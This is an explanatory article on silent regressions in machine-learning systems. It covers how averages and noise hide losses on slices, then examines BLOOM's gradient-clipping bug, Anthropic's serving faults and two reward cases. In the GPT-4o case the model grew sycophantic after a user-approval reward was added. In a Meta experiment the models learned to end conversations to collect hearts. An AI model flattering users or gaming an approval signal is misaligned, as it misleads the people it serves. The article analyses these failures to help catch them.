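# Monitoring for silent performance regressions in learned and adaptive systems

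## What is a silent performance regression, and why can an average hide it?

A silent performance regression is a loss of quality that follows a change to a system, triggers no error, and does not visibly change the metrics people are watching. "Regression" is a software engineering term for something that worked before an update and no longer works after it, and is unrelated to regression in statistics. In ordinary software, a regression often shows up as a crash or a failed test. Learned systems tend to fail less conspicuously. A spam filter that has become worse still classifies every message, and a language model that has become worse still writes fluent text.

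A learned system gets its behaviour from parameters fitted to data, rather than from rules that people write line by line. An update rule computes new parameters from data, gradients (the directions in which small parameter changes would reduce the error) or rewards (scores for outputs). Many learned systems stay fixed between releases. An adaptive system keeps changing its parameters or state after deployment, so it may undergo many small updates that no engineer has reviewed.

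Engineers judge quality by scoring outputs against labels, which are the correct answers or outcomes, and averaging the scores into an aggregate metric such as overall accuracy or mean reward. A slice is a defined subset of the cases that is scored separately, such as one language, task type, user group, or server type.

Operators of conventional software watch response times, throughput and error rates, but these can all look healthy during a silent regression. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their accuracy, fairness or safety deteriorates. Whether a regression is silent depends on the monitoring as well as the fault. For example, an operator who charts only overall accuracy can miss a fall in accuracy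 on Portuguese requests that a separate chart for those requests would make obvious.

### Changes in the system and changes in the world

Quality can also fall when nobody has changed the system, because of a distribution shift, which is a change in the cases the system receives or in the relation between cases and correct answers. Practitioners often call a change in the cases "data drift" and a change in the relation "concept drift". *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) lists both as causes of decaying performance, alongside bugs in the pipeline that prepares data for the model.

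Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the effect of a shift as a sum. They keep the model fixed and follow its average loss, an error score where higher is worse, from an old setting (0) to a new one (1). Let $Z_0(x)$ be the expected loss on a case $x$ under the old relation between cases and outcomes, and $Z_1(x)$ the expected loss under the new relation. If $M_{\text{old}}$ and $M_{\text{new}}$ stand for averages over the old and the new cases, then

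$$\text{change in average loss}=\underbrace{M_{\text{new}}(Z_0)-M_{\text{old}}(Z_0)}_{\text{different cases}}+\underbrace{M_{\text{new}}(Z_1-Z_0)}_{\text{different relation}}.$$

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) makes a finer distinction between an increase in hard but familiar cases and poor performance on cases that were rare or absent in training.

Neither formula has a term for an update, because the model is the same on both sides. If the operator replaces version $f$ with version $f'$ while the world is moving, the change in average loss $L$ becomes

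$$L_1(f')-L_0(f)=\underbrace{L_1(f')-L_1(f)}_{\text{effect of the update}}+\underbrace{L_1(f)-L_0(f)}_{\text{effect of the world}}.$$

A chart of the live score over time can hide a regression if the cases change too. Suppose the old version scored 90% in March and the new version scores 90% in April. If April's cases were easier, so that the old version would have scored 91% on them, the update lowered the score by one percentage point even though the chart is flat. Detecting this drop requires running the old version on April's cases as well.

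A frozen reference is an unchanged copy of a system, kept for comparison. Ceross and Zhu (2026) build their audits on one in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. They score the updated model and the unchanged original on the same independent labelled cases and take the difference, so any change in the world affects both scores. The result applies only to those cases, since an update that improves performance on last year's cases can worsen it on this year's.

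A monitor is any measurement or check that people run to learn whether a system still works. It can sit in four places, and its position determines how well people can use it to distinguish the effects of an update from the effects of changes in the world.

Monitoring during training tracks quantities from the run itself, such as the loss curve, the size of the gradients, or a training invariant, which is a rule that should hold at every step of a correct run. For example, copies of the same weights should stay equal. There are no users yet, so an anomaly points to the run or its data. But these quantities only indirectly measure the quality that users will experience.

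Before release, engineers can run both versions on the same labelled test cases, so any difference in results comes from the update or from chance. But those cases don't cover all the inputs and conditions that occur in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that evaluations before deployment are mostly done in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world dynamics.

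During a staged release, often called a canary release, a small share of traffic goes to the new version while the old one serves the rest. If the routing is random, both versions serve users from the same week, so changes in the outside world have little effect on the comparison. But the new version handles few cases, and their labels may not exist yet.

Once everyone is using the new version, the monitor has the most cases but the least to compare them with, unless the operator kept a frozen reference. Participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether anyone had established performance baselines at all. There is also little evidence that live monitors work. In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests,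 and nine evaluated the monitoring in live production.

### The arithmetic of an average

Divide all cases into slices that do not overlap. Slice $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the cases and has accuracy $a_i$ before the change; afterwards the values are $w_i'$ and $a_i'$. The aggregate is $A=\sum_i w_i a_i$, and subtracting the old aggregate from the new one gives

$$\Delta A=\underbrace{\sum_i w_i\,(a_i'-a_i)}_{\text{change within slices}}+\underbrace{\sum_i (w_i'-w_i)\,a_i'}_{\text{change in the mix}}.$$

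On a fixed test set the shares do not move, so the mix term is zero and each slice counts in proportion to its size. Take a test of 5,000 cases in which one slice holds 2% of them. An update lowers accuracy on that slice from 90% to 80%, which doubles its error rate. The contribution to the aggregate is 0.02 × (−10) = −0.2 points. A gain of about 0.2 points on the other 98% of cases cancels it exactly:

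| | Cases | Right before | Right after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slice | 100 | 90 | 80 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Everything else | 4,900 | 4,410 | 4,420 | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| All cases | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Such a cancellation results partly from how teams choose which updates to release. They usually release an update because its aggregate score rose or held steady, so when a released update performs worse on one slice, it tends to perform better on others.

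The average in the table is correct, since the system gives 4,500 right answers both before and after. But judging the system by that average means accepting that ten new failures in one place are offset by ten repairs in another. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, but it is much harder to accept if the slice with the new failures is one group of patients.

The formula also shows how far a slice can fall without setting off an alarm on the aggregate. If the alarm goes off when the aggregate falls by $t$ points, a slice with share $w$ can fall by up to $t/w$ points first, even if no other slice improves. With a threshold of one point, a 2% slice can drop from 90% to 40% accuracy. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another, a difference that may not matter clinically. If the whole difference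 fell on a tenth of the patients, accuracy for those patients would be 20 points lower.

Real models behave this way. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) studied three open language models of eight to nine billion parameters before and after compression, which reduces the computing resources a model needs by storing its weights at lower precision or removing some of them. Among other things, they measured the share of test items on which a model preferred the stereotyped answer. Under one method at 3-bit precision, that share rose by about 6 points on items about men and fell by about 4 points on items about women, while the overall change was near zero. Under another method, it fell by 53.1 points for the occupation "secretary" but by 2.2 points overall.

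The 95% interval for the "secretary" figure runs from −77.7 to −14.1, so the direction of the change is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. Picking out the most extreme of many occupations also tends to overstate the size. A fall in stereotyped preference is not a harm in itself, so the result is evidence that behaviour can change a great deal while the average barely moves, but not that quality was lost.

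Gains and losses also cancel out among individual cases within a slice. At mild compression, where the standard metrics suggested little damage, Wu and colleagues found that 22% to 35% of previously correct answers on one set of factual questions had become wrong. Correct answers that become wrong after an update are called negative flips. The net change in accuracy is gains minus losses, and *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates this with two updates that have the same net effect, although one breaks one case in ten and the other breaks three in ten.

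### The noise floor

Without the offsetting gain, the update would break ten cases in the slice and repair none anywhere. Accuracy on the test would fall from 90.0% to 89.8%, a drop that might go unnoticed.

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a larger population of possible questions. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ questions, roughly its typical distance from the true value, is

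$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{5000}}\approx0.0042,$$

or 0.42 points. A 95% interval reaches about 0.83 points either side of the score. The loss of 0.2 points is less than half of one standard error.

If the two versions face separate samples, both scores are uncertain, and the standard error of their difference rises to 0.60 points. About 173,000 labelled cases per version would then be needed for a true loss of 0.2 points to equal the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, and even that test would miss the loss about half the time. A live system may eventually collect that many cases, but waiting for them would delay any alarm. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, reports that even a 2-point gap, ten times the loss in this example, is frequently within the noise on a few thousand items.

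The floor can be higher than the simple formula gives. Questions often come in related groups, such as several about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may fail them all. On the reading benchmark DROP, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for these groups, compared with 0.44 without. Live traffic could have the same problem if a few heavy users send most of the requests.

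It can also be lower if both versions answer the same questions, because the analyst can then use the paired difference on each question, which partly cancels differences in difficulty between questions. If the update had broken exactly ten answers and changed no others, the standard error of the paired difference would be only 0.06 points, and the loss would be easy to detect. Updates usually change other answers too. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of a single score. In the running example, that is again 0.42 points, although it may be less for two closely related models.

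Part of this noise arises because a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Averaging over repeated answers reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest significant difference at 11 points for separate samples with one answer each, and at 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. The rest of the noise comes from the choice of questions, and repeated runs on one fixed test set cannot reveal it. A score that changes little between training checkpoints may therefore be less certain than it looks.

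More data and better statistics reduce noise, but when gains elsewhere cancel out a loss, the average still won't show it because the true average hasn't changed. Measuring the affected slice directly helps with both noise and cancellation, but the result can still be unclear if the slice is small. For example, if each version is tested on a separate sample of 100 cases, a drop from 90% to 80% is two standard errors, which is borderline.

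### When the mix of cases moves

In live use the shares change from week to week, so the mix term also affects the average. The main example in *Visualizing Statistical Mix Effects and Simpson's Paradox* (Armstrong and Wattenberg, 2014) is American wages. Between 2000 and 2013 the median weekly wage rose by 0.9% after inflation, but it fell in every educational group: by 7.9% for workers without a high school diploma, 4.7% for those with only a diploma, 7.6% for those with some college and 1.2% for college graduates. The overall median rose because the number of employed graduates, who earn more, grew from 27.8 million to 37.0 million, while the least educated group shrank.

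The same can happen to a model's accuracy. Suppose 60% of requests are short, with 95% accuracy, and 40% are long, with 80% accuracy. The aggregate accuracy is 89%. An update then lowers accuracy by one point on both kinds of request, while the share of short requests grows to 70%. The new aggregate is 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 79 = 89.5%. The update subtracts 1 point and the shift toward short requests adds 1.5, so the aggregate rises by half a point even though the system got worse on both kinds of request.

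A full reversal looks puzzling to an analyst who splits the data. Armstrong and Wattenberg think the milder cases are in some ways more dangerous, because a mix effect that only shrinks or enlarges a change doesn't look odd.

One remedy is to hold the shares at fixed reference values and report only the change within slices. This works only for slices that someone has defined, and it discards changes in the mix, which may be the interesting part because users who get bad answers may leave. If half of the users in the running example's slice leave, its share falls from 2% to about 1%, and the aggregate recovers about 0.1 of the 0.2 points it had lost, even though the answers have not improved.

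### Metrics near their ceiling, and metrics of something else

A metric may also barely change because most of its test cases are too easy to reveal a regression. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, and any recent version passes 950 of them. The old version also passes 40 of the 50 hard cases and scores 99.0%, while the new version passes 32 and scores 98.2%. If each version were tested on a separate sample, this difference would be about one and a half standard errors. But if half of live requests are hard, accuracy in live use falls by 8 points.

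The main problem here is that the test has too few cases on which the two versions could differ. Noise matters less, since the standard error shrinks as a score approaches 100%. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures how well a benchmark separates models, which it calls signal, by dividing the largest gap between any two models' scores by the mean score. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good guide to whether decisions made with small models carried over to large ones, but the ratio of signal to noise did better. The paper studies choices made during model development, and its models differ more than two successive versions of one product usually do, so a benchmark with a good ratio there may still not be sensitive enough to detect a regression.

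Finally, the metric may measure something other than the quality that was lost. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined threshold optimization, which adjusts a classifier's decision cut-offs to satisfy a fairness constraint. The classifier met the constraint, and an audit of fairness alone would have correctly recorded an improvement. But accuracy fell by 13.3 points over the whole population, and it also fell for the worst-off group. The audit would have missed this loss because the fairness metric does not include accuracy, not because of averaging or a shortage of data.

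People often choose metrics because the data are readily available. Practitioners at workshops described by Rao and colleagues named this "streetlight effect" as a major obstacle. They also named Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people use it as a target. A metric can improve as the system breaks. Wu and colleagues tracked calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. It tended to fall when models were compressed, and it fell furthest in models that had collapsed, because their accuracy and confidence were both close to zero.

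## How can a small change to a training rule degrade behaviour while the curves stay smooth?

Training curves can mislead in the same way, because they plot the loss or reward that the update rule optimises, which can keep improving while the behaviour people want gets worse. This happened to BLOOM, a large open language model, in 2022, and to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in 2025. In a milder case, later OpenAI models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins.

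### Gradient updates and clipping

Write $\theta$ for the list of a model's parameters and $L(\theta)$ for its loss on a batch of training cases. The gradient $g$ has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The simplest update rule moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,g_t.$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, and the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number. Most large models are trained with a more elaborate rule, such as Adam, which also adjusts each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradients.

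Some batches produce a gradient many times larger than usual, and one such step can undo a lot of training. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32b* (2026), a programmer's account of training a model with 163 million parameters, attributes these gradients to "cliffs", places where a tiny change in a parameter alters the loss sharply. The standard protection is gradient clipping. Engineers choose a maximum length $c$, and the program shrinks any gradient that exceeds it:

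$$\tilde g_t=s_t\,g_t,\qquad s_t=\min\!\left(1,\frac{c}{\lVert g_t\rVert}\right),\qquad \lVert g\rVert=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

If the length (or norm) is 4 and the maximum is 1, every entry shrinks to a quarter of its size, so the step gets shorter but keeps its direction.

A faulty update rule can still produce a healthy-looking loss curve, because many different steps reduce the loss. For a small step along any direction $u$,

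$$L(\theta-\eta u)\approx L(\theta)-\eta\,(g\cdot u).$$

The loss falls whenever the dot product $g\cdot u$ is positive, meaning that $u$ points less than 90 degrees away from the gradient. A rule can easily meet that condition while taking steps of the wrong length for some parameters. So a falling loss is evidence that the updates point roughly downhill, but only weak evidence that they are the updates the engineers intended.

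### BLOOM-176B: copies that drifted apart

BigScience, an open workshop of more than a thousand researchers, built BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. According to BigScience, the main training run started on 11 March 2022, using 384 graphics processors (GPUs) of a French public supercomputer. It took about three and a half months.

A model of this size does not fit on one GPU, so the engineers combined several ways of dividing it up. One was tensor parallelism, which cuts a layer's large weight matrices into pieces and gives each GPU in a group one piece. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes how the GPUs process their pieces at the same time and then combine the results. The LayerNorm layers, which rescale the numbers passing between the larger layers, are among those too small to be worth cutting. They hold less than 1% of the weights, so each GPU in a group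 keeps a full copy of them. The copies start equal and should receive the same updates, so they should stay equal throughout training.

These copies complicate clipping because a program that computes the gradient norm across many GPUs must count each gradient only once, as *Computing global gradient norm in distributed training* explains. If four GPUs each report the gradient of the same LayerNorm weight, the square of that gradient enters the sum four times. The program should therefore skip the duplicates when it computes the norm, but include them when it clips the gradients.

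*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which introduces TrainCheck, a tool for catching such errors during training, reports that BLOOM's training software mistakenly clipped the LayerNorm gradients on only the first GPU of each group. In slides for a talk on the paper, Jiang and colleagues explain that the instruction for skipping duplicates was in the wrong branch of the code, the one that selects gradients for clipping. The error was in the BF16Optimizer, part of Microsoft's DeepSpeed library for training large models. The optimizer's developers had written it shortly before the run, when the team was under pressure to start because its time on the machine was limited.

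A toy calculation shows the drift between two copies of one LayerNorm weight. Both start at 1.00, use a learning rate of 0.1 and receive the same raw gradient, but the software clips the gradient to a maximum norm of 1 for only one copy.

| Step | Norm of the whole gradient | Clipping factor | Gradient of this weight | Clipped copy | Unclipped copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
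| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.09 |

After $T$ steps the gap is

$$\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-s_t)\,g_t.$$

Steps without clipping leave the gap alone, because $s_t=1$. Steps with clipping change it, and although a later gradient of the opposite sign may happen to narrow it, nothing in the update rule pulls the copies back together. (Under Adam the numbers would be different.)

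The loss stays normal because each GPU's piece of the model adapts to its own copy of the LayerNorm weight. Suppose the second GPU multiplies its copy by another weight, $v$, and the product should be 1. If the copy is 0.87, training settles on $v\approx1.15$, so the product is 1 and the loss is as low as it should be. The error appears when someone merges the pieces into a single file, which keeps only one LayerNorm copy because the copies are supposed to be identical. If the file keeps the copy at 0.96, the second GPU's product becomes 1.10, 10% too large.

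Engineers merge the pieces of the model to use it after training, or during training if they have to change how they divide it among GPUs. According to Jiang and colleagues, BLOOM's engineers found the fault by chance after ten days, while investigating a different error. By then the run had used about 92,000 GPU-hours, about 9% of the roughly one million it needed.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced the fault in a small language model that they trained on program code, with each layer split across four GPUs. Merging the weights raised the loss on test data by 2.74% after 2,000 steps and by 4.67% after 4,000. On validation data, the increases were 1.14% and 3.05%. The damage grew with training, as expected from the toy calculation. But we can't infer from two measurements on a small model how much worse a merged BLOOM would have been after three and a half months, and the gap may not keep growing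 at the same pace.

The team worked around the problem by averaging the copies of the LayerNorm weights across GPUs each time the model ran, using code that thomasw21 (2022), an engineer on the project, proposed on 24 March in *Sync layer norm*. The first version mistakenly overwrote each stored weight with the sum of all the copies. This bug was easy to notice because a test crashed when it tried to resume training. The log of a later correction to DeepSpeed includes the line "Also clip all tp rank parameters", where "tp rank" means a GPU's position in its tensor-parallel group. It is unclear how long the repair took, since Jiang and colleagues give different figures in the paper and in the slides. Hugging Face later described the whole training run as "surprisingly smooth and without major problems".

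Bugs of this sort still occur. A more recent fix to DeepSpeed concerns the same optimizer. In some configurations, it added the last portion of each batch's gradient only after the GPUs had averaged their results. With eight GPUs and four portions per step, the average lost 7/8 of a quarter of the gradient, or about 22%. Users noticed because runs that should have been equivalent drifted apart. Someone with only one of those runs would have had little reason to suspect a bug.

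### GPT-4o: a reward that favoured agreement

Unlike BLOOM's software, which failed to do what its engineers intended, the software in the GPT-4o case apparently worked, and the problem came from what the company had set it to optimize.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, other programs score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines many reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

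On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

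The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not say how the rewards were weighted or describe any experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs reward contributed.

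An invented example shows how a modest change of weights could do this. A user shares a weak business plan, and the model can write a candid reply or a flattering one. The primary reward gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With weight $w$ on the thumbs reward and $1-w$ on the primary reward, the totals are

$$R_{\text{candid}}=0.8(1-w)+0.5w=0.8-0.3w,$$

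$$R_{\text{flattering}}=0.6(1-w)+0.9w=0.6+0.3w.$$

The two are equal at $w=1/3$:

| Weight on thumbs reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.66 | Candid |
| 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.69 | Candid |
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

Changes that are harmless separately can together raise the effective weight of user approval above one third. Suppose the weight starts at 0.20, and one change adds 0.08 and another adds 0.07. A test of either change alone would find that the candid reply still wins, because the weight stays below one third. The two together raise the weight to 0.35, so the candid reply loses.

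In practice the switch is less abrupt, because trainers usually penalize the model for moving far from where it started. With a standard penalty of strength $\beta$, the odds of a flattering reply at the optimum are the starting odds multiplied by $e^{(R_{\text{flattering}}-R_{\text{candid}})/\beta}$. If 10% of replies are flattering at the start and $\beta=0.02$, training to the optimum makes about 4% of replies flattering at a weight of 0.30 and about 45% at a weight of 0.40.

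During the run with weight 0.40, the average reward rises gradually from 0.684 to 0.698 as flattering replies become more common, so the curve looks healthy. A separate chart of the primary reward would show its average falling from 0.78 to 0.71. Comparing the total reward with an earlier run's total doesn't reveal this decline, because changing the weights changes what the total measures.

A controlled experiment at Meta supports the general mechanism. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a chat model identically except for the weight on a reward that predicted whether users would react with a heart. The other weights, for helpfulness and safety, stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, the results were:

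| Weight on the heart reward | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A separate reward model produced the helpfulness scores offline, so they are estimates of what human annotators would prefer. Users tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, which explains the "bye" column. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The models trained on this reward began closing conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so the 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies.

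Han and colleagues also found that, across ten earlier models, the average predicted heart score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate of heart reactions. They suggest using the score to block bad releases, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The other checks matter because the least helpful of the three versions had the best heart score.

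*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated improvement of a deployed chat model, reports a similar problem with thumbs-up data. A model that predicted thumbs-up agreed well with the project's main preference model when the developers used it to compare versions, but it was unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often skipped the button after a clarifying question and pressed it after a final answer, so the signal favoured long answers over questions. They also pressed it at the end of conversations, where pleasantries are common. The developers linked this bias to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem and kept the signal only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies.

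### Why OpenAI's review did not stop the update

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harms that a malicious user might cause, but the users in this case were not malicious. None of the evaluations required for deployment measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process.

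OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users during the same period. Those users seemed to like it, but the company judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, training on that feedback makes a model more sycophantic and also improves its results on this test. A larger test would have measured approval more precisely but kept the same bias.

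An informal check came closest to catching the problem. Before each launch, experienced staff spend time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update had good evaluations and a favourable A/B test, and OpenAI chose to launch it despite the testers' subjective impressions. It later called this "the wrong call".

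Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone did find the version too sycophantic. In that account, the version won its A/B test because users came back more often, and management released it because they prioritized engagement. If that is right, OpenAI detected the regression before release, and its mistake was to give its metrics more weight than a clear warning. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company has since promised to treat behaviour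 problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good.

### The goblins: a reward that spread beyond its setting

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much less serious change. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. No evaluation score collapsed and no training metric spiked. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. When OpenAI looked into the model's verbal habits, a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed, because the words were still rare.

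The habit grew more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". If $m$ is the average number of mentions per response across ChatGPT, the rates are

$$\text{Nerdy}: \frac{0.667}{0.025}\,m\approx26.7\,m,\qquad \text{all others}: \frac{0.333}{0.975}\,m\approx0.342\,m.$$

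The rate under Nerdy is therefore about 78 times the rate elsewhere. It is only 27 times the overall average, because that average includes the Nerdy responses.

The concentration could have come from something other than training. The model had instructions to be playful when using the Nerdy personality, and people who choose that personality may talk about fantasy games more than others do. OpenAI therefore took outputs that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning, and compared the reward scores of those with "goblin" or "gremlin" to those without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher. A difference in what users ask about cannot explain this, since the tasks were the same. The percentage is a share of datasets and does not measure how much higher the scores were.

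The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins became more common without them too. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion. Equal relative growth can mean very different absolute increases, since doubling turns 78 mentions into 156 but one mention into two. Such spreading is plausible because the model uses the same parameters under every personality, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. OpenAI inferred the spread from the two rates rising together, but training an otherwise identical model without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test.

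The goblin mentions also spread through training data. Companies often reuse text that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Once goblins were common in the rewarded text, some of that text became fine-tuning examples. A model trained on them mentioned goblins more often, and its output could enter the next set of examples. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

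OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding agent. Filtering by word takes some care because "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were part of the same verbal habit, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

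This was more a quirk than a loss of ability. OpenAI reported no decline in answer quality apart from style, and some users presumably enjoyed the goblins. The case is useful mainly because the word "goblin" is easy to count. A tendency to agree too readily or skip caveats could spread by the same routes and be much harder to find with a text search.

### What the cases share and where they differ

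In each case, training succeeded at the task the update rule set. BLOOM's loss was low for the model as it ran, with each GPU using its own copy of the LayerNorm weights, but the loss curve did not measure the merged model that people would use. Sycophancy could raise GPT-4o's combined reward, and goblins could raise the Nerdy reward. One would expect smooth curves from such faults, because the optimizer makes steady progress on a quantity slightly different from the one people care about.

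The cases differ in how precisely anyone could have stated the error beforehand. In BLOOM, identical copies had to stay equal, so a program could have checked them at every step and raised an alarm the first time clipping took effect, without any judgement about what makes a good language model. There is no comparable rule for how agreeable a chatbot should be. To catch GPT-4o's regression, OpenAI would have needed a separate measure of sycophancy, which would have required deciding where warmth ends and flattery begins. Counting mentions of goblins is much easier, but someone has to think of looking for them first.

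The cases also differ in how the damage could be undone. BLOOM's engineers could average the copies and continue training, and OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o within about a day. But restoring an older model would not have removed the goblins from the fine-tuning data, which was already being used to train the next model.

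## What happens when the fault lies in the software around the model?

In all three of those cases, training had changed the model's weights. Behaviour can also get worse while the weights stay the same, because users reach the model through other software. That software picks the server, assembles the text the model reads, and chooses each word from the probabilities the model computes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has twice traced weeks of complaints to this software. It explained the faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

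### Three faults on the servers, August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers use it through Anthropic's own service, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, so the engineers have to keep several implementations of the same model equivalent.

On 5 August the routing software began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to these servers. The share of misrouted requests reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. It peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004%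 on Vertex AI. Anthropic did not explain why these servers gave worse answers.

The output corruption began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. With the new configuration, a performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

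The compiler fault came from an attempt to fix a different problem. Before drawing a token, the software keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. Claude is too large for one chip, so this means sorting numbers stored on different chips. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the software on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should always pick that token, so they added a workaround.

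They later traced the problem to rounding. The model computes its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, can move some operations to 32 bits because they run faster that way. At 32 bits, a token with a probability of 0.4010 ranks above one with a probability of 0.4005. The 16-bit format has steps of about 0.002 in this range, so it rounds both to 0.4004 and they tie. Operations at different precisions can therefore rank different tokens first, and this mismatch sometimes made the most probable token disappear.

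On 25 or 26 August 2025 (its post-mortem gives both dates), Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed the rounding problem. The engineers also removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed its cause. But the workaround had been hiding another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the top tokens. This method should have made mistakes only among the least likely ones, but it returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

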